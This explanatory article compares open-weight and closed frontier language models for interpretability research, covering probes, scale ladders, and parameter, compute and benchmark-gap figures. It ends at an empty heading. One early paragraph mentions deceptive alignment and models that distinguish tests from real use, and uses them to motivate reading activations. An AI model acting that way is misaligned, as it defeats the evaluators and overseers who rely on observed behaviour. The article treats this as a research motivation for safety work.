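# The gap between the largest open-weight models and frontier systems

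## Why do researchers study open-weight models at several sizes?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. A closed frontier system is one of the most capable models of its time, and people outside the company that built it can use it only through that company's products or programming interface. Interpretability researchers need a model's parameters to study what happens inside it, so those outside the companies work on open-weight models. This leaves them unsure whether their findings also hold in the larger closed systems. To get some evidence, they usually take the same measurement in small, medium and large open-weight models and see how the result changes with size.

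### What outsiders can open

The models are large language models, neural networks that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. "Parameters" means nearly the same thing as "weights", and "8B" means eight billion of them. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed when people use the model. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. They are computed afresh for every prompt and are lost unless someone saves them.

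Researchers who have a model's weights can run it on their own machines, save every activation, and overwrite some of them to see whether the answer changes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) calls this white-box access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send queries and see the outputs.

Access to models has more than two levels. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) starts with models that nobody outside the company can use, followed by models behind a chat application, models that other software can query, and models that customers can train further on their own examples without receiving the weights. All of these count as closed. Downloadable models come next, and most of them are open-weight but not open source, because the developer withholds the training data and training code.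 A researcher can inspect every number in such a model and still not know what text it was trained on. Closed models are closed only to outsiders, since the developer's own staff can read the activations whenever they like.

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models confuse moral goodness with good grammar or a high price. For closed systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only evidence came from asking the models to rate sentences one at a time from −10 to +10. For nine open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the researchers also recorded activations to see whether the confusion existed inside the models.

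Ratings alone are not enough, partly because a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, argue that safety measures based on behavior are not robust to deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other aim. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Suppose two models call an act "wrong", one because it has learned what examiners like to hear and the other because something in it marks the act as wrong. Their transcripts would be identical, but their activations might differ, and that possibility is the main reason to examine them.

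### Reading a judgment from activations

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, give models the unfinished sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and check whether "justified" or "wrong" is the more likely continuation. Here, "the model judges the act permissible" need only mean that "justified" is more likely, which doesn't require the model to have a conscience.

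The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. The smallest model that Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* has 16 layers and a vector of 2,048 numbers. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the final vector at the last token, so anything that makes "justified" more likely must have changed that vector by then.

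A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. To build one for permissibility, the researcher writes a few hundred short descriptions of acts, gets the model's verdict on each, and saves the residual-stream vector *h* at the last token, at some layer partway up. The probe itself is one line of arithmetic:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

That is, the probe multiplies each number in *h* by its own weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant *b*. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that *s* is high for acts with the verdict "justified" and low for acts with the verdict "wrong". The researcher then tests the probe on acts that weren't used in the fitting, and only this test gives much evidence that the probe has found something. Reblitz-Richardson's probes have 2,049 adjustable numbers and are fitted to 64 sentences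 each. With so many adjustable numbers, a probe can nearly always separate the sentences it was fitted to, whether or not it has found a pattern that holds for other sentences.

What a probe detects depends on how its training examples are labeled. A probe trained on the model's own verdicts is trained to detect whatever correlates with the model's judgment. With labels from human annotators, it is trained to detect information about what people consider permissible, which can be present in a model without affecting its behavior. Reblitz-Richardson's probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones, so they detect whether a sentence is about morality but not what the verdict is.

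A value representation is a pattern in a model's activations that encodes what the model treats as good, preferred or permitted. One candidate is the list of weights *w* in a permissibility probe, which picks out one direction in the space of activations. Cho and colleagues found another candidate without training a classifier. They averaged the activations over 48 sentences about morally good acts, subtracted the average over 48 sentences about bad ones, and took the difference as the moral direction. A new sentence's moral score is how far it lies along that direction. They checked these scores against human ratings of 464 other scenarios.

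A successful probe identifies only a candidate, because it can succeed for reasons unrelated to moral judgment. Liga and colleagues point out that their example sentence has a moral subject, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally", and that a component that changes the model's answer could be responding to any of these. They propose writing pairs of phrases that differ in a few tokens, including pairs about manners or prudence instead of morals, and showing everything with and without the word "morally". *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) raises a deeper concern. In a simulation with two hidden variables, a linear readout recovered both almost perfectly from a network with random, untrained weights, once the network was about a hundred units wide. A successful readout is therefore weak evidence on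 its own. Intervention gives better evidence, and it also requires the weights. Researchers remove the direction from the activations, or flip it, and see whether the verdict changes.

### The same measurement on every rung

A scale ladder is a series of models of increasing size, called rungs, on which a researcher repeats one measurement. For example, a researcher might apply the permissibility probe to models of 1, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, then plot the probe's quality against model size. Each model is roughly six to nine times as large as the one before, so a logarithmic size axis gives the steps similar widths.

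Several things can happen to the representation on the way up:

- It persists. The probe works about as well at 405 billion parameters as at 1 billion, which gives some reason to think that tools built on small models will carry over.
- It sharpens. The probe makes fewer mistakes on each rung, and monitoring a model from the inside gets easier as models grow.
- It moves. The best layer to read from shifts, or one direction splits into several, and a recipe copied from the small model looks in the wrong place.
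- It disappears. The probe drops to guessing. Either the larger model no longer encodes the property, or it does so in a form that a linear probe cannot read, and the probe alone cannot tell these apart.

A representation could plausibly move to a different layer as models get larger, since the choice of layer matters even within one model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which Bürger and colleagues trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones, and in small models the probe worked best on the middle layers. A comparison across model sizes that reads only the last layer, or only layer 12 in every model, could report that a representation had disappeared when it had only moved to another layer.

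In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, for example, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The probes covered six tasks, such as spotting false statements or harmful requests, and every probe for a given task was tested on the same 36,000 examples. Wu and Wei measured probe error, defined as 1 − AUROC. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so an error of 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfect. Suppose AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.95 to 0.975 over three evenly spaced model sizes. On an ordinary plot, the improvement seems to level off. But the error halves each time, from 0.10 to 0.05 to 0.025, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale with no sign of leveling off. The two plots would therefore lead a reader to opposite conclusions about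 what to expect from larger models.

Kutluozen and colleagues' warning applies especially to comparisons across model sizes. Larger models usually have wider residual streams. In the two dense models that Reblitz-Richardson compares, the vector grows from 2,048 numbers in the 1-billion-parameter model to 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter model. A wider vector gives a probe more numbers to use, so the probe could perform somewhat better even if the larger model had learned nothing more about permissibility. The size of this effect in language models is unclear, because Kutluozen and colleagues tested simulated networks and vision models. A sensible control would be to probe an untrained network of the same width at each model size and compare its results with the trained model's.

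The largest open-weight model matters more than the smaller ones because the systems that people worry about are larger still. Researchers could check a trend line's predictions at sizes between the available models. Nobody outside the companies that build closed systems can check its predictions above the largest open model, so that model is the last place where a bend in the trend could show up. Without the 405-billion-parameter model, the largest would have 70 billion parameters, and the size ratio between it and any given closed system would be nearly six times greater.

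The largest open-weight models are the most expensive to study. Reblitz-Richardson ran every experiment on one laptop, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. At the common two bytes per parameter, the weights alone of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes. This probably explains much of why studies stop at smaller sizes. Liga and colleagues stopped at 14 billion parameters, Cho and colleagues at 32 billion for activations, and Wu and Wei at 72 billion.

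### When size is more than one number

A single number is enough to describe the size of a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A sparse model, or mixture-of-experts model, contains many expert sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It therefore has two sizes: its total parameters, which are all those it stores, and its active parameters, which are those it uses for one token. Reblitz-Richardson probed a sparse model that stores 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion of them for each token. These definitions don't determine whether, when models are ordered by size, it belongs next to a dense model with 1 billion parameters or one with 7 billion.

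A further way to place a model is by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that its developer spent on training it. For pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, a standard approximation is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. If a developer trains a dense model of 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the compute is 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹³, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. A sparse model that stores 100 billion parameters but activates 8 billion per token comes to the same figure on the same text. The formula leaves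 out some of the work of attention on long texts, and everything that happens after pre-training.

### From the top rung to the frontier

Researchers who use open models of several sizes to draw conclusions about a closed frontier system must account for differences in size, architecture and training. Developers publish little about how they build their most advanced models, as Bengio and colleagues note, so outsiders often cannot measure these differences. Capability comparisons help only somewhat. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the closed frontier, but researchers cannot convert that lag into a difference in parameter count, let alone use it to infer differences in activations.

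Studying a series of open-weight models at several sizes directly addresses the gap in size. Researchers can extend a trend from the series to a closed system, which may be larger than any model they studied, but the trend has to hold over that range. There is also a gap in architecture, because developers of the largest open-weight models have moved from dense to sparse designs. A series of dense models therefore ends below the sizes of most interest, and a closed system may differ from both dense and sparse open-weight models in ways its developer has not disclosed.

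The gap in training is easy to overlook because a plot against model size doesn't show it. After pre-training, developers post-train a model, which includes rewarding it for some outputs and penalizing it for others. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from size alone. This is a problem for a permissibility probe because developers use post-training partly to change what a model will call acceptable. All 20 models in Wu and Wei's series are base models, which have not been post-trained. Such a series can track a representation through a hundredfold increase in size, but it can't show how a company's post-training changes that representation.

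## How large do open-weight models and model families get?

The largest open-weight model by total parameters is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot released it in only one size, so researchers have no smaller models of the same design to compare it with. The largest models in families with many sizes are much smaller. Qwen2.5, a dense family that Alibaba released in seven sizes in 2024, has a maximum of 72 billion parameters, and newer dense families have a maximum of about 30 billion. Kimi K3 therefore has almost 40 times as many parameters as the largest Qwen2.5 model.

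### The largest single model

The record for total parameters in an open-weight model nearly tripled in a year. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) presents a sparse model with about 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Two other Chinese companies then released larger models. Chen (2026), in *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*, reported for Reuters that DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 each had 1.6 trillion parameters. Moonshot retook the record with K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026).

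Moonshot put K3's weights online on 26 July. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model architecture revised after that date, lists K3 as the largest open-weight release so far. The big releases with confirmed weights since then have been smaller. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, on 29 October, after three weeks of extra training (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). In November, the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi released *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six models unrelated to Kimi K2. The largest has about 375 billion total parameters.

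Two announced models would rank just below K3 in size. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, within days of K3's launch, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer on a Chinese financial news site. Chen reported that the company MiniMax was developing a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. No release of weights has been confirmed for either model or for DeepSeek's V4.1 Pro, so the tables below leave out all three.

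The order changes if "largest" means the most parameters used per token. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is dense, so it uses all 405 billion. That is almost four times as many as K3 and eight times as many as V4-Pro.

### Which model took the most compute to train?

The table applies the 6*ND* approximation to the best-known open-weight models. In names such as "235B-A22B", the first number is the total parameter count and the second is the active count. The less familiar developers are Z.ai (GLM-5), the Allen Institute for AI (OLMo 3) and Arcee AI (Trinity).

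| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 8B | about 15T | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 70B | about 15T | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 405B | 15.6T | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.5B | 0.5B | up to 18T | 5.4 × 10²² |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72B | 72B | up to 18T | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3 32B | 32B | 32B | up to 36T | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
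| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 235B | 22B | up to 36T | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 397B | 17B | no published figure | unknown |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 31B | no published figure | unknown |
| OLMo 3 32B | 32B | 32B | about 5.5T | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32B | 32B | 22T | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 375B | 23B | 15.1T | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Trinity Large | 400B | 13B | 17T | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 37B | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
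| GLM-5 | 744B | 40B | 28.5T | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B | 13B | 32T | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 49B | 33T | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04T | 32B | 15.5T | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 104B | no published figure | unknown |

Llama 3.1 405B, the dense model from 2024, used the most pre-training compute of the models with a known token count. It used more than eleven times as much as DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later with more total parameters, and about four times as much as V4-Pro, which has four times Llama's total parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about twice as many as Meta used. But each token passes through only 49 billion parameters instead of 405 billion, and the extra text makes up for only a small part of that difference.

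Ranking models by total parameters also gives a different order from ranking them by training compute within some families. Qwen3's dense 32B model took more compute than its sparse flagship, which has seven times as many parameters. K2-Horizon's dense 32B model took about twice as much as its 375B flagship, partly because the flagship also trained on less text.

Qwen2.5, the longest dense family, comes close to the giant sparse models in training compute. The estimated compute for Qwen2.5 72B is about 80% of V4-Pro's, although V4-Pro has 22 times as many total parameters. The Qwen figures are upper limits because Alibaba gives the size of the whole training corpus, and some of the models may have been trained on less of it.

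K3 is the one model in the table that could have overtaken Llama. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it trained K3 on, nor how many GPU hours it used, as 华尔街见闻 points out. To match Llama 3.1 405B, K3 would need

*D* = 3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.1 × 10¹³

or about 61 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used the same amount of text as for K2, K3's compute would be 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, level with V4-Pro. With Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, the largest count in the table, it would be 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three-fifths of Llama's. A guess based on ratios points the other way, though. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 670 tokens per active parameter, and the same ratio would give K3 about 70 trillion tokens and slightly more compute than Llama. K3 probably falls short, since 61 trillion would be far more text than any other developer in the table reports using, but the order remains uncertain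 until Moonshot publishes the number.

One limitation of these figures is that they leave out post-training compute, which developers rarely publish. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on Moonshot's report, mentions 51.2 million sandboxes, or isolated practice environments, that Moonshot created for K3's training and evaluation. But V4-Pro's total would match Llama's pre-training figure only if DeepSeek had used almost three times as much compute for post-training as for pre-training.

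The other limit is that a FLOP used in 2026 probably yields more performance than one used in 2024. Moonshot claims in *Kimi K3* that changes to architecture, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into performance. Llama 3.1 405B can therefore rank first in compute without being the most capable open model, and nobody would now choose it for its capability. It matters for research on scale because it is the only model in the table in which researchers can study what happens to a representation when every token passes through several hundred billion parameters.

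### How high do families with several sizes reach?

The second table lists the sizes within each family. It covers the main general-purpose releases and leaves out versions for coding or other special uses.

| Family | Dense sizes | Sparse sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | none |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | none |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B |
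| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B, 27B | 35B-A3B, 122B-A10B, 397B-A17B |
| Gemma 4 | E2B, E4B, 31B | 26B-A4B |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | none |
| K2-Horizon | 0.9B, 3.7B, 7B, 32B | 36B-A4B, 375B-A23B |
| Trinity | none | 6B-A1B, 26B-A3B, 400B-A13B |
| DeepSeek-V4 | none | 284B-A13B, 1.6T-A49B |
| DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5, Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | none | one size each |

(The E in Gemma's small models stands for "effective", because Google's count leaves out some large lookup tables.)

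Qwen2.5 has the best range of dense model sizes in the table. Its largest model has 72 billion parameters, 144 times as many as its smallest, and each model is at most about three times the size of the next one down. Wu and Wei's study of safety probes also stopped at 72 billion, which is about the limit for a dense series with closely spaced sizes. The dense models in newer families cover a smaller range. Qwen3 and K2-Horizon end at 32 billion, Gemma 4 at 31 billion, and Qwen3.5 at 27 billion. In this respect, the options for studying dense models across sizes have not improved since 2024.

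Llama 3.1 extends to a much larger model, but it comes in only three widely spaced sizes. Researchers can extend the range downward with the 1B and 3B models that Meta later released as Llama 3.2. But Meta made these partly by cutting down and distilling larger models, so they aren't just smaller versions trained in the same way.

Suppose a probe for permissibility has an error of 0.10 on the 8B model and 0.05 on the 70B model. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes predicts an error of about 0.029 at 405 billion parameters. If the measured error is 0.04, the trend may have started to level off. But a fairly noisy measurement on any one of the three models could produce the same result, and Llama has no model at 150 or 250 billion parameters that would help distinguish the two explanations. With Qwen2.5, a researcher can fit the line to the five smallest models and test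 it on the other two.

Sparse families have only recently included enough sizes to be useful. Qwen3.5 and Trinity each have three sparse sizes, and the largest in each has about 400 billion total parameters. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the two smaller Trinity models as steps in a scaling ladder, which Arcee trained partly to check its data, architecture and training recipe before the expensive run. By the 6*ND* formula, the two together took less than a fifth of the compute of the large model. Other developers presumably train small test models too, but may not publish them.

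These families span a narrow range of active parameters. Trinity grows from 1 billion to 13 billion and Qwen3.5 from 3 billion to 17 billion, so even their largest models do less computation per token than a dense model with 27 billion parameters.

Sparse models with more than 400 billion total parameters come in families of one or two sizes. DeepSeek-V4 has two, and the larger has 5.6 times the total parameters and 3.8 times the active parameters of the smaller. Researchers can compare the two models, but they can't tell whether the trend is straight, because a line fits any two points perfectly. Kimi K2 is smaller than Kimi K3, but Moonshot changed how K3's layers pass information to one another, so a difference between them might come from the design instead of the size.

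The largest model researchers can study within a family therefore depends on how many sizes they need. If they need seven dense sizes, they can go up to 72 billion parameters. If three are enough, they can reach 405 billion, or a similar total in a sparse family. Outside researchers also have access to individual models of up to 2.8 trillion parameters, which can show whether a representation exists at that size but not how it developed.

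### Why did developers stop releasing very large dense models?

The main reason is the amount of computation required. Training and running a model both take arithmetic in proportion to its active parameters, which in a dense model means all of them. A dense model with V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on the same 33 trillion tokens, would take about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 33 times as much as V4-Pro and more than eight times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Meta needed up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train that Llama model, and switched to a sparse design for its next generation, Llama 4.

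K2-Horizon offers unusually direct evidence that sparse models can perform nearly as well as dense ones. The institute trained a dense 32B model and a sparse 36B-A4B model on the same 22 trillion tokens. With one-seventh of the active parameters, the sparse model matched the dense one or came within a few points of it on every benchmark in the comparison. This is only one pair of models, tested by its own developer, and the sparse model also has a new attention component that the dense one lacks, so sparsity may not fully explain the result. Even so, such a large reduction in active parameters gives developers a strong reason to choose sparse models.

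Saving compute when a model is used may matter even more than saving it in training, since a developer trains a model once and then runs it for years. Sirovatka and colleagues point out that reasoning models write tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of intermediate text before they answer. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a 100,000-token answer takes about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations on Llama 3.1 405B and about 1 × 10¹⁶ on V4-Pro, not counting attention. A company that runs its largest model for paying customers faces this difference on every request.

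Developers have also used their compute to train on more text instead of adding active parameters. Under a 2022 rule named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, a fixed training budget gives the best results at around 20 tokens per parameter. Meta stayed fairly close to this with Llama 3.1 405B, at about 39. DeepSeek-V3 had 400 tokens per active parameter, and K2 had 484. An August 2025 analysis in *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, found that the ratio for open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold per year since 2022. The Chinchilla rule covers only the cost of training. When developers also count the cost of running the model, one with fewer active parameters and more training text is often better value.

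Chips also constrain the Chinese companies that now release most of the largest open models. 华尔街见闻 estimates that Moonshot has thousands of Nvidia Hopper chips or equivalent, but no large installations of the newer systems that link dozens of chips into one fast unit. Moonshot hasn't disclosed its hardware, so this is an outside guess. If it is roughly right, a dense model with trillions of parameters was never a realistic option for the company.

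Active parameter counts could still rise. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues that open developers have improved post-training quickly while leaving most of their base models near 1 trillion parameters, and that the gap to the best closed models will widen unless pre-training grows too. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2. Another increase of that size would bring a sparse model's active count close to Llama's 405 billion, with total parameters in the trillions.

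### What does it take to run the largest model?

Sparse models reduce arithmetic but not memory use. Any expert may be needed for the next token, so all of them must be kept in memory, and memory use depends on the total parameter count. In K2-Horizon, the weights of the sparse 36B-A4B model take up 75 GB and those of the dense 32B model 70 GB, although the sparse model needs only a seventh of the arithmetic. The weights of the 375B flagship take up 758 GB, close to the 810 GB of Llama 3.1 405B.

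At two bytes per parameter, K3 would be about 5.56 TB. The download is only about 1.56 TB because Moonshot stores most of the weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. The 4-bit version of an older model is usually an approximation made after training, which may change the activations. K3's 4-bit weights are the original, and Moonshot trained the model to work with them from the start of post-training, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. Researchers can study the downloaded weights without wondering how a more precise version would behave.

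Holding 1.56 TB takes at least 20 accelerators (specialized AI chips, usually GPUs) with 80 GB of memory each, before counting any working memory. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more, connected by very fast links, to serve the model efficiently. The experts sit on different chips, so each token's vector has to travel to the chips that hold its 16 experts and back in nearly every layer, and slow connections would leave the chips idle. A researcher who only wants to run a few hundred sentences once can tolerate slow answers and may manage with less. The model card on Dell's Hugging Face page lists a server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible. Eight of those chips have about 2.3 TB of memory in total, enough for the weights.

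The activations are easy to store. K3 has 93 layers, each producing a vector of 7,168 numbers, so saving one vector per layer takes about 1.3 MB per token at two bytes per number. Saving only the last token's activations for a few hundred sentences takes a few hundred megabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

Software is a harder problem. Moonshot released some of the code it uses to run K3, including a library for communication between experts, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Such code is built to produce text quickly, so a researcher has to add a way to read and overwrite activations midway through the model's computation while the model is spread over many chips. Converting the weights to 16 bits for ordinary research tools requires the full 5.56 TB, or about 70 chips with 80 GB each. By contrast, K2-Horizon's dense 7B model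 takes up 18 GB and fits on one good graphics card.

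## How far beyond them are the closed frontier systems?

The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. On benchmarks, the best open-weight models do about as well as the best closed ones did four to ten months earlier. The largest training compute estimate for a closed model is 86 times the estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about the same benchmark results. Nobody outside the companies knows how many parameters the closed models have, and Kimi K3 may be larger than some closed systems that outperform it.

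### Parameters

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter counts of their frontier models, so most figures in circulation are rumors. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), collects several of them. Michael Truell, who runs the coding-software company Cursor, said that Opus and GPT models were similar in size to Cursor's model, which has 1.5 trillion parameters. The blogger thinks he meant Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Guesses for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are closer to 3 trillion, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, is rumored to have 10 trillion.

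If these numbers are right, K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is nearly twice the size of Opus 4.8 and a little over a quarter the size of Mythos Preview. The numbers could easily be wrong, and they don't include active parameter counts.

Price is a weak clue to a model's size. Larger models cost more to run, but companies also set prices by what customers will pay and what chips they have. Anthropic charged $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview and $25 for Opus 4.7, which fits Mythos being several times larger. Moonshot's launch price for K3 was $15, according to *Kimi K3*. That price would suggest K3 is smaller than Opus 4.7, but K3 is larger if Truell is right about the Opus models.

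### Training compute

Epoch AI publishes compute estimates for both open and closed models. The figures below come from its May 2026 data, except for the Llama row, which comes from its October 2025 edition. The last column is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Scores shift a little between editions.

| Model | Access | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
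|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open-weight | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 128.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | open-weight | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| Grok 4 | closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open-weight | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
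| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open-weight | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | no score |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | April 2026 | no estimate | 158.2 |

xAI's Grok 4 took about 13 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, 52 times as much as V4-Pro and 86 times as much as K2.5. GPT-5 took only 1.7 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B and about 11 times as much as K2.5. A researcher who extends a trend upward from one of these open models has to extrapolate by the same factors. From Qwen2.5 72B, the top of the longest dense ladder, the factors are at least 64 to reach Grok 4 and 8.5 to reach GPT-5.

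Epoch itself labels the GPT-5 and Grok 4 figures "speculative," and it would not be surprising if either were off by a factor of two. An error that large could mean that GPT-5 used less compute than Llama.

The most capable closed model is not always the one trained with the most compute. Transformer's news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 had followed the trend of earlier GPT models, it would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer.

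No comparable estimate exists for closed models released in 2026. Epoch AI's May table leaves the compute field empty for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that summer Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Epoch also estimates that frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run one year after Grok 4 would use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 260 times V4-Pro's figure. One outside guess for Anthropic's largest 2026 model is about half that much compute. Both figures are too uncertain to plot as data points.

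### Capability

ECI rests on item response theory, a method from educational testing. A pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Epoch treats models as the pupils and whole benchmarks as the questions:

*expected score* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. *a* sets how steeply scores rise around that point. Epoch fits all these values at once to every score it has, which lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with GPT-5 at 150.

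Epoch AI converted the gap from points to months for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the highest-scoring open-weight model available that day and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. It judged significance by resampling the benchmark scores and refitting the index many times. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch treated it as having plausibly caught up. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11). In the October 2025 analysis, which went back to January 2023, the averages were three months and 7 points.

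The 5% rule favors open-weight models. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so by their central scores K2.6 was at least five months behind. But K2.6's uncertainty range is 148 to 159, so it could be level with several models newer than Gemini 3 Pro.

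The 8-point gap also fits a longer lag. Epoch AI calculates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. Six or seven months therefore probably summarizes the May data better than four.

Even that may be too short, because most benchmarks are public. Their questions can leak into training data, and developers can tune a model to them. One check is to set a threshold at every 5% of a benchmark's score and count the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each one. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that no open-weight model passed until DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 threshold crossings, the recent lag is four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

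Flaws in the private tests may account for part of that difference. Evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which could have helped its models pass thresholds early. But Epoch also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and K3 fits that pattern. scaling01 notes that on FrontierMath it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

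The lag in cybersecurity is similar. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its index of cyber skills, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, which was released in June. GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow tasks and like Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer ones, which put it four to seven months behind. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models.

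### Where does Kimi K3 stand?

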